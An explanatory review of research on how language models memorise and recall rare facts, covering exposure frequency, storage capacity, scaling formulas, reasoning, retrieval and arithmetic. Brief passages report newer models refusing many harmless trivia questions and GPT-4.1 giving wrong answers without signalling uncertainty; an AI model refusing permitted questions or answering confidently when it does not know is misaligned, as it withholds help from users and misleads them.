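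A strict threshold is also hard to reconcile with the largest BLOOM model's 25% accuracy on questions with only about ten relevant documents. But that model has 25 times as many parameters as the larger OLMo, and some of its correct answers may be guesses or come from documents that the entity linker missed.

Real exposures aren't evenly spaced either. In a shuffled corpus, the poet's 50 documents would fall at random, with roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one came up in the last 1,000 steps. The finished model would then retain at least 31% of the gain from that document. Two facts with the same count can therefore end training with different probabilities because of the order of the batches.

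### Why varied wording matters

Paraphrasing had little effect on how long models retained the invented facts, but it matters much more for whether a model can use a fact to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the simplest version of the corpus, each person had one biography of six sentences in a fixed order. After pretraining a model on all the biographies, they trained it further on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

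The model could reproduce the biographies word for word, but it largely failed to answer questions about people in the second half, with 0% accuracy in some cases. Larger models, longer pretraining and different settings for the later training did not fix this. Accuracy improved greatly when the pretraining text described each person in several ways or presented the sentences in shuffled order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. When the wording had varied, the probes could recover a person's attributes almost entirely from the activations at the name. Otherwise, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. For example, if every text about Dante read "Dante was born in 1265 and grew up in Florence", a model could learn to produce "Florence" after that whole string without connecting it to the name alone.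 The question "Which city did Dante come from?" repeats the name but not the rest of the string, so the model may fail to answer it.

This is one way a model can store a fact without being able to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues reported for recent large models. It also means that a thousand copies of one page may help a model answer a question about Dante less than fifty independently written pages would, even though the copies mention him many more times.

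Another remedy was to pretrain on questions as well as biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining text, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even though each of those people had only one fixed biography. Rewording the biographies of some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also raised accuracy for people whose biographies were left unchanged. In a web corpus, different writers describe many of the same people in different words, so fixed wording should be less of a problem for a model trained on web text than for one trained only on single biographies.

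### Two bits per parameter

Even with ideal text, a model can store only a limited number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated this limit in bits in a later part of their *Physics of Language Models* series. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. A birth date takes 16 bits, and a whole biography, leaving out the name, about 47.6.

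They used the probabilities a model gave to the correct values to calculate how much it had learned. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 in 300 has learned none of the 8.2 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has learned 7.2 of them. They added up the bits for all the people in the corpus and divided the total by the number of parameters.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and trained on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures per fact, they stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models with capacity to spare learned their whole corpus almost perfectly. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly four million of these biographies. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the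 knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

After 100 exposures per fact, models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter, half as much as after 1,000 exposures. Filling a model to its limit takes 1,000 exposures per fact, but a model with spare capacity may need far fewer to learn a single fact. At 100 exposures, models built like LLaMA or Mistral stored 1.3 times less than models built like GPT-2, but at 1,000 exposures the designs were nearly equal.

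Models that saw 1,000 different versions of each biography stored slightly more knowledge than models that saw one version 1,000 times, apparently because the latter used some capacity to memorize the exact sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that models trained on varied text could answer questions about most of what they had stored, so the figure of 2 bits measures more than recitation.

### Competition from the rest of the corpus

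The corpus contained only these biographies. To test the effect of adding other text, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model saw each of them less than once on average. The rest came from the target biographies, with 100 exposures per fact as before. The model stored about 20 times less knowledge from the target biographies than it had without the filler. With 300 exposures, it stored three times less than in the original 100-exposure result, and with 1,000 it stored 1.3 times less.

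The filler made training eight times longer, so the useful facts came up eight times less often per step. But the loss comes mainly from text full of new details that the model has no chance to learn, not from this wider spacing. When the filler consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people repeated over and over, the spacing was the same and there was no loss. Marking the useful biographies with a special token at the start, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold.

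Extra exposures do not always make up for the competition. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies with FineWeb-Edu and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. The researchers call such a jump a phase transition.

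The researchers then trained the smaller model sixteen times longer, keeping the share at 20%. It was trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's unmixed corpora, a third as many exposures were enough to fill a model to capacity. Each person appeared in the small model's training data about once every 170 million tokens. Chang estimated that the larger OLMo would lose all its gain only after an interval hundreds of times longer. The experiments used different model and batch sizes, so the intervals aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that forgetting between exposures is not the only obstacle.

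Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a problem of packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity reduces its average error most by spending each bit where it helps most. If biographies make up a share r of the text and each fact has a frequency p within them, storing one bit about a person reduces the average error by r × p. The same bit spent on the patterns of ordinary web text reduces it by (1 − r) × v, where v is the improvement that one more bit would bring on that text. The best use of the capacity includes the biographies only if

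r × p > (1 − r) × v

As a model grows, it captures the most useful patterns of web text, so v falls and rarer facts become worth storing. The change is abrupt in these experiments because every person appears equally often and all the facts therefore cross the threshold at the same point. In a real corpus, frequencies vary widely and facts cross the threshold one by one, which would produce the gradual slope that Kandpal and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues also expect less visible jumps in mixed sources such as Wikipedia.

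The theory describes a perfectly trained model, which real training only approximates. For the 70-million-parameter model, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the biographies' share of the text while that share was above 40%. Below 40%, the number grew much faster, at an estimated rate that was at least exponential. The threshold may be a point where learning becomes impossibly slow rather than a strict limit, though the practical result is much the same.

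The knapsack account also predicts that deleting part of a source can help a model learn more from it, because each remaining fact comes up more often if the source keeps its share of the training text. Gu and colleagues tested this with a set of 1.28 million biographies. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost none of them, even when they made up as much as 30% of its training text. Keeping a random quarter of the people raised accuracy to 23.5%, and keeping 56.25% raised it to 39.8%. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy fell back to near zero.

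In a more realistic test, they continued training a 410-million-parameter model on text that included Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. They added short entries that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and kept the overall share of biographical text at 10%. When the entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned about four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned about 20 times as many. Near the threshold, a small change in how often facts appear can therefore greatly change how many the model learns, and no single conversion from document count to accuracy would capture this.

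### The plateau before recall

Early exposures may also contribute less than later ones because the model has not yet developed a mechanism for recall. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models with about 44 million parameters on similar biographies and tested them on wordings that had not been used for each person in training. The models first learned which values were common overall, such as which cities people tended to come from. Performance then plateaued at the level achievable without information about any individual. The models began to link people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the corpus.

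During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the attribute is predicted. Without these patterns, when a model predicts the wrong birthplace, training spreads the corrections over irrelevant words and makes hardly any at the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau in place of its own, and the new model had no plateau.

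Uneven frequencies can shorten this phase. Zucchet and colleagues varied the exponent α of the frequency distribution, which is 0 when everyone appears equally often. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, which is less uneven than the Zipfian value of 1. A few very common people seem to be enough to form the attention patterns, which then work for everyone else. This may partly explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities helped the others. If the distribution is too uneven, the model overfits to the common people and the plateau gets longer again.

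After the plateau, an uneven distribution slows learning because the rarest people take the longest to learn. The best distribution was therefore more uneven when training was short or there were many people to learn. Training first on a small group and then on everyone at equal frequency worked better than any fixed distribution tested.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large models trained on the web, because their corpora contain many kinds of facts at once, and attention patterns learned for one relation may serve others. Chang and colleagues did see something similar in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. After 170 billion tokens of training, its gains from the invented passages fluctuated so much that the researchers could not fit most of the forgetting curves. The gains were steady at later checkpoints.

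Zucchet and colleagues also took a model that had learned about one group of people and trained it on a new group. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the old group, while it had learned very little about the new one. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the new associations probably overwrote old ones in the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers. Mixing in text about the old group reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

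## How far larger models close the gap on rare facts

Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size in the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested. They took the questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted each BLOOM model's accuracy on them against the logarithm of its parameter count. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). They extended the line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match human annotators and a strong system trained to answer such questions. The estimate was more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 instead, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

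The estimate assumes that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. The BLOOM models span 2.5 powers of ten, and the estimate extends their trend by nearly seven more. It also assumes that the corpus and training method stay the same as BLOOM's. The target is demanding because the annotators, unlike the models, could consult Wikipedia. The safest conclusion is that making BLOOM bigger was not a practical way to teach it rare facts.

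Kandpal and colleagues expected little from more text either. If each tenfold increase in relevant documents adds ten percentage points, a corpus five times as large would add about seven, and only if every fact became five times as common. The high correlations between the five corpora suggest that new sources would cover the same facts as the old ones, in which case they would not help much.

### One formula for size and frequency

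Smith and colleagues combined model size and topic frequency in a single formula, which they fitted to the references that models produced from memory:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex. The coefficients α and β give the weight of a tenfold increase in each, and γ shifts the whole curve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The fitted values were α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. (This α has nothing to do with the Zipfian exponent.)

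The reasoning behind the formula treats recall as picking out a signal from noise. Suppose that a model represents each concept as a direction in a space of N dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, and reading out one concept also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so this noise shrinks as the space grows. The signal grows with the concept's frequency f in the training text, say as f^b. The model recalls the concept if

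f^b > 1/√N

If b is 1, a hundred times as many dimensions cut the noise tenfold and bring concepts that are ten times rarer within reach.

Smith and colleagues then assume that N grows as a power of the parameter count, P^c, and that the facts within a topic follow a Zipfian distribution with exponent z. Every fact down to a certain rank then rises above the noise, and the share Q of facts that the model can recall is

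Q ∝ P^(c/(2zb)) × S^(δ/z)

where δ is, as before, the exponent that links a single fact's frequency to the number of works on its topic. The logarithm of Q is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the fitted formula. Smith and colleagues chose σ to keep the result between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that other accounts could fit the data too.

The researchers fitted the formula to 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model had to list ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad ones such as energy (8.6 million works) to narrow ones such as mini-grid electrification (747). Removing duplicates left 3,661 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Another language model judged whether the reference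 was relevant to the topic. The quality score is the product of these two results.

The first author co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked its results by hand on 288 references. It never accepted an invented reference as real. It failed to confirm 17 real references, all of which contained at least one error.

The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, with size alone accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for the other 18. Within single model families, the share explained was 74 to 94%, but each of these figures comes from a straight line fitted to only three to six models. Much of the remaining variation probably reflects differences in training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 version of the same size scored 0.05.

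The formula gives the following predictions for a topic with a million works and a topic with a thousand. The last two rows are beyond the range of the fitted models.

| Parameters | A million works | A thousand works | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
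| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

As models grow, the gap between common and rare topics therefore widens before it closes. Small models do badly on both. Larger models do well on the common topic first, and they catch up on the rare topic only when they have little room left to improve on the common one. The gap is widest at about 130 billion parameters.

On the flat stretch at the bottom of the curve, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, models filled in templates. Only 22 of the 215 references from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model were verifiable, and eight of its nine in political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. On the ramp, the share of fully verified references rose from 30% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Many of the other references mixed a real paper with a wrong author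 or year. The gains flattened out towards the ceiling. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose sizes are undisclosed, scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median citation count of Llama 3.1's correct references was 2,419 at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. This supports the idea that larger models recall rarer facts, since the models generated the references without being told which papers to name.

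### Why the trade-off looks so mild

On the ramp, the curve is nearly straight, so it is easy to calculate how much larger a model must be to make up for a rarer topic. In the Llama family, quality rose by 0.224 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Across all the families, it rose by 0.080 for every tenfold increase in works on the topic, so moving to a topic with a tenth of the works lowers quality by 0.080. To recover that, a Llama model needs about 2.3 times as many parameters, because 0.080/0.224 is about 0.36 and 10^0.36 is about 2.3. The constants of the S-shaped formula give a factor of 2.0.

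This seems far more hopeful than needing a model with 10^18 parameters, because doubling a model's size is routine. Even the hardest topic, rural school dropout prevention, looks almost manageable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 on it, and Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90. The rounded constants in the paper give about 33 trillion, but both figures are only 20 to 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

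The two estimates measure rarity differently. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents for each fact, while S counts works on a whole topic. A fact may become only slightly more common as its topic grows. Under the formula for Q, a size factor of 2.3 implies that δ is about 0.18 if b and c are both 1, the reference values that Smith and colleagues use. Each fact would then appear only about 1.5 times as often if its topic had ten times as many works.

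Under the same assumptions, a fact that is itself ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many parameters. To answer questions with 10 relevant documents as well as the largest BLOOM model answered those with 10,000, a model would need to be a million times BLOOM's size. This is about 2 × 10^17 parameters, which falls between Kandpal's two figures. The agreement may be luck, because b and c are uncertain, but it shows that the two studies need not conflict.

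The tasks also differ. A model asked for ten references on a topic can name the ten it has seen most often, but a model answering a trivia question has to recall one particular fact, however rare, and gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

### Facts that few other facts compete with

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, went back to counting individual facts. They argue that the number of documents that contain both subject and object is not enough, because it ignores how often each appears without the other. Their measure starts from

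I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂ [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

where P(s), P(o) and P(s, o) are the shares of documents that contain the subject, the object and both. The fraction compares how often the two appear together with how often they would do so by chance. They take the logarithm of I and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. They call the result MI, after mutual information, the quantity in information theory that it resembles. To include model size, they raise MI to the power 1 + 1/log₂ Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters. This gives size-dependent mutual information, or SMI.

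The researchers tested it on 12,671 facts of 15 relation types and on 24 models, three of which they trained themselves. The models ranged from 14 million to 176 billion parameters. Each model completed 20 phrasings of every fact 20 times. For each model, the researchers then grouped facts with similar scores and fitted a line to the groups' average accuracy.

For Pythia-12B, the plain document count gave an R² of 0.60 and SMI gave 0.86. Among the fifth of facts whose names appear together least often, R² was 0.05 for the plain count and 0.76 for SMI. The plain count's R² was bound to fall somewhat, because the counts vary little within this group, but SMI still separated the facts the model answered well from the others.

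One reason is that a rare name with few competing associations can be easier than a famous one. In their data, the football club Csepel SC appeared in 398 passages, 172 of which also mentioned Budapest, and their model completed the sentence about the club's headquarters correctly 66% of the time. Paris and Europe appeared together in 3.8 million passages, but the model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time, since "France" is the more obvious continuation. Guessing may also contribute. The model did well on the citizenship of Liis Lemsalu, whose name sounds Estonian, and the earlier PopQA results showed that models can often infer nationality from a name.

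Despite its name, SMI barely depends on model size. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, it rises only from 0.486 at 14 million parameters to 0.491 at 176 billion. Adding the size-dependent exponent raised R² by only 0.003 to 0.004. Because Jiang and colleagues fitted each model separately, that test could not show whether the formula predicts differences between models. Nearly all the improvement over plain counts comes from accounting for how often the two names appear apart.

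They also observed that accuracy levelled off between 53% and 63% in the larger models, even for facts with the highest possible SMI, and inferred that pretraining alone can't make a model retain everything. The Paris example suggests that part of this ceiling comes from how the test works. The test counts "France" as an error and averages over phrasings as unusual as "[S]'s cradle was in", so a model may lose points on a fact it has learned.

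### Seven levels of obscurity

In a much larger comparison of model sizes, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,311 questions. Many ask for the founding year of an institution, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions into seven levels based on the smallest of six reference models that answered each one correctly. The table gives the average gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in parameters among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

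| Level | Smallest reference model that answered | Gain per tenfold increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size secret | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Over all levels combined, accuracy rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in model size, and a straight line explained 91% of the variation. As the S-shaped formula predicts, size adds little on the easiest questions, which most models already answer. It adds the most on questions of middling difficulty and has barely begun to help on the hardest. Average accuracy over many facts can therefore rise steadily while accuracy on any particular kind of fact rises in a burst.

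The study's design makes the link with model size look somewhat tighter than it is. Li defined the levels by what larger models know and smaller ones don't, and dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. The remaining questions were therefore ones on which size tends to help. Refitting the line without each model in turn hardly changed the result, but the refits used the same questions, so they don't test the effect of selecting questions this way.

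Results on level 7, the hardest, need the most caution. An earlier version of the study deducted points for wrong answers and reported scores near zero for every model on this level. Two outside readers found that the scoring did not match its description and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty. Li removed the penalty, and the strongest models now score between 22 and 28% there. Some of their correct answers are probably lucky guesses, and Li found nine questions that were too easy for the level.

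On Li's questions, newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Under the densing law, a rule of thumb for reasoning tests, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If the law held for these questions, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by 1.3 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, but the measured rise across 100 open models was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that better training can compress a skill, but a fact such as a founding year has to be stored in full. This is consistent with the limit on bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found using synthetic biographies.

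The trend may also be flat because Li counted refusals as wrong answers, and some newer models refuse more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the level 5 questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 21.5 points lower overall. The calculation excluded these proprietary models, but a similar rise in refusals among open models could hide a modest improvement.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number in use. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Among models of this type, the total explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores, and the number in use explained only 41%. Smith and colleagues also found that such models followed the general trend when plotted by total size. The experts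 that a model doesn't use for one token evidently hold facts it uses for another.

Li's results also support the distinction between a common topic and a common fact. For obscure entities, those with Wikipedia articles in at most five languages, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For entities with articles in at least 16 languages, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge without mentioning the year it opened. A larger model may therefore answer many questions about a famous subject correctly and still get a simple fact about it wrong.

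### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

All these studies score models' answers, so they can't show whether larger models store more facts or retrieve more of the facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues tested the two separately. They gave models the start of the original Wikipedia article to test storage, and questions alone to test recall. They collected eight responses to each task from each of 13 models, more than four million in total. In the storage test, they did not let the models reason before answering, because reasoning might let a model work out a fact it had never stored.

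A passage of about 100 words could still reveal the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that can't be guessed from the preceding text, and results for Google's small Gemma 3 models suggest that they mostly succeeded. The 1-billion-parameter version stored at most 15% of the facts by this test. A stronger model may infer more from the same words, so its storage score could be somewhat too high.

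From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% to 23%. But the share that it had stored and couldn't recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40%.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. The difference was much larger for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Of the facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored, it could recall 85% of the popular ones directly but only 63% of the rare ones.

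Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Yet when the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for any model. The models had stored the connection in both directions, but could recognise the answer more easily than produce it. Rewording the questions without reversing them made no measurable difference.

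### Does the test reach the long tail?

Wikipedia is a favourable place to look for stored facts, since even its least visited pages cover subjects that somebody considered worth an article. Calderon and colleagues also discarded any fact for which a model with web search found more than one answer or asked for clarification. They kept 2,150 of about 5,000 candidates. Facts that are hard to find or poorly documented were probably discarded more often than others. The researchers describe their facts as relatively prominent.

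Li's hardest level, level 7, probably covers even rarer facts. It includes researchers with only a few dozen citations, and even the strongest models miss about three-quarters of the answers. This doesn't contradict the 95 to 98% that Calderon and colleagues measured for storage, because Li gave the models no article to complete, and the failures could be failures of recall. But reasoning before answering, which often helps models recall stored facts, helped on easier levels and not on this one, which suggests that many of these facts were never stored. This evidence is indirect, because level 7 consists of questions that all six reference models failed, and they may have failed some because the question or its official answer was faulty.

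The claim that large models have stored nearly everything should therefore be limited to the kind of facts Wikipedia covers. Nobody has yet run the storage test on facts from sources such as parish records or local newspapers, and such facts may appear in the training data once or not at all.

### What reasoning before the answer brings back

Reasoning partly helps models recall facts that they have stored but can't readily retrieve. Calderon and colleagues call this "thinking", which includes both the hidden reasoning of newer models and step-by-step reasoning prompted by instructions. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on the others. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11 to 12% of all the facts.

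Reasoning can help a model answer even a question that involves no steps, such as where Oasis played its first concert. It seems to work mainly by helping the model find facts it has already stored, perhaps by bringing up related words that resemble the original text. In the models built to reason that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of stored facts but only 5 to 20% of facts the models had not stored. Models may still derive some facts from others, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts needed to derive it. The models' answers also became more consistent when they reasoned, so Calderon and colleagues ruled out the possibility that reasoning helps mainly by varying the answers until a correct one turns up by chance.

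Other tests found smaller benefits from reasoning. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that it raised scores by 2.3 points on average and improved them in 18 pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points overall and rose from 17% to 46% on level 6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points. Li attributes many of the losses to models refusing more often when they reasoned.

In Smith and colleagues' study, reasoning raised the reference quality score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the 14-billion version's score from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32-billion version's from 0.29 to 0.21. The versions with reasoning also used different sampling settings, so these changes may not be due to reasoning alone. Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from the scoring. Under Calderon's strict recall test, a model that already answered three of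 the four questions about a fact could get credit for the whole fact by improving on the fourth, whereas Li asked each question separately.

### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval gives the model a document that states the fact, so the model doesn't need to have memorized it. Kandpal and colleagues estimated the most this can help by supplying the right Wikipedia passage, as a perfect search would. They also tested a realistic search with the GPT-Neo models. For each question in Natural Questions, they used BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, to pick three Wikipedia paragraphs to add to the prompt.

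With the three paragraphs from a simple search, the models were more accurate however many relevant documents a question had, and they gained most on questions with few. Their accuracy on rare facts was no longer especially low. No realistic increase in size could have had the same effect for these models, which date from 2021 and 2022.

The search still depended mildly on frequency. BM25 found a paragraph containing the answer less reliably when the corpus had few documents relevant to the question. If a fact appears in only one article, the search has one chance to find it and will miss it if the question uses different words. Even so, the search needs only one document that it can find, while a model may need hundreds of exposures to learn a fact.

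Retrieval helps with a rare fact only if the collection being searched has a document that contains it. The experiment could not test what happens without such a document, because the answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia and the researchers searched Wikipedia. Retrieval does not help a model with a fact that appears only in an unscanned archive.

A system that searches only when the model is unsure relies on the model to detect gaps in its memory, and models differ widely in how well they do this. On Li's three hardest levels, when GPT-4.1 failed, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining at least 98% of the time, compared with 3 to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. Such a system built on GPT-4.1 would hardly ever search for the rare facts it most needed to look up.

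## Arithmetic accuracy and how often a number appears

A model has to get Dante's birthplace from its training text, whereas one procedure multiplies any pair of numbers. A model that has learned the procedure should multiply 23 by 18 about as well as 24 by 18, however often 23 and 24 appear in its training text. Arithmetic is therefore a cleaner test than trivia of whether a model has learned something general. The answers are also easy to mark, and researchers can generate thousands of questions that differ only in their numbers.

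Razeghi and colleagues ran this test on three models from 2021: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion.

### GPT-J on eleven tasks

Two of the tasks were plain multiplication and addition, with questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions per task. In two more tasks, the symbol "#" replaced "times" or "plus", so the model had to infer the operation from solved examples in the prompt. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, with up to 100 questions each. The researchers gave the model 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples and averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

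They used three counts for the arithmetic questions: how often the first number occurs in the Pile, how often it shares a five-word window with the second number, and how often it shares one with the answer. For each count, they calculated a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

When the ranking uses only the first number, each tenth contains about ten numbers. Even the least frequent of them appear millions of times in the Pile, so none is rare in the ordinary sense.

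The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent and its gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

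GPT-J's 77.6-point gap means it got at least 77.6% of the products right for the most common first numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. Its accuracy when multiplying 24 differed by more than 20 points from its accuracy when multiplying 23. The GPT-Neo models were less accurate, and the products they got right mostly involved the most common numbers.

For time conversion, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the number appears near the unit, as in "24 hours". They expected these tasks to be easier than general multiplication because the multiplier never changes.

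| Conversion | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
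| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

In most of these tasks, extra examples raised accuracy mainly on common numbers, which widened the gap. Individual results are noisy because each tenth of the 100 questions contains only ten. In the weeks-to-days task, for example, the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, while accuracy hardly changed.

Converting decades to years is the exception, with a gap of 38.8 points with two examples but at most 2.9 with four, when accuracy had reached 96.7%. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model generalised because the task only requires adding a zero to the number. The gap also has to vanish as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that gets 99.6% of the questions right can't average below 96% on its worst tenth.

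### Does the gap show that the model doesn't reason?

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason would not do much worse on less frequent terms, so the gap casts doubt on how far these models generalise. They make no causal claim and warn that they may have missed confounding factors. They also think closing the gap might be necessary to show that a model reasons, but would probably not be sufficient.

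The model gets 64% of these products wrong, which is enough to show, without frequency counts, that it has no reliable procedure for multiplying. The gap also shows that its correct answers cluster on certain numbers, but frequency is only one possible reason for this.

Number size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. When the first number is 2, 49 of the 50 products in the test have one or two digits. When it is 87, the product has four digits in 39 of the 50 cases. A procedure with a small chance of error at each digit would produce an accuracy gap between 2 and 87 even if both were equally common. People who know long multiplication also make more mistakes with 87 × 46 than with 2 × 46, so such a gap alone doesn't show that a model can't multiply.

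Size can't explain the difference between 23 and 24, but 24 also appears in more of the times tables that children learn, and a single pair is weak evidence. The time conversions are somewhat more helpful because numbers such as 48 and 72 are common next to "hours" without being small, and the gaps for these conversions are still large. However, the pretraining text may contain the answers themselves, such as the fact that a day has 1,440 minutes.

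Tokenisation is harder to separate from frequency. GPT-J's tokeniser builds its vocabulary by merging strings that often occur together, so a common number is more likely to get its own token, and a rarer one may be split. This applies especially to the answers, which run up to 4,950. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of number errors, lists tokenisation, the geometry of number representations and the distribution of the pretraining data as separate root causes. In GPT-J, though, low frequency could have reduced accuracy partly through the tokeniser.

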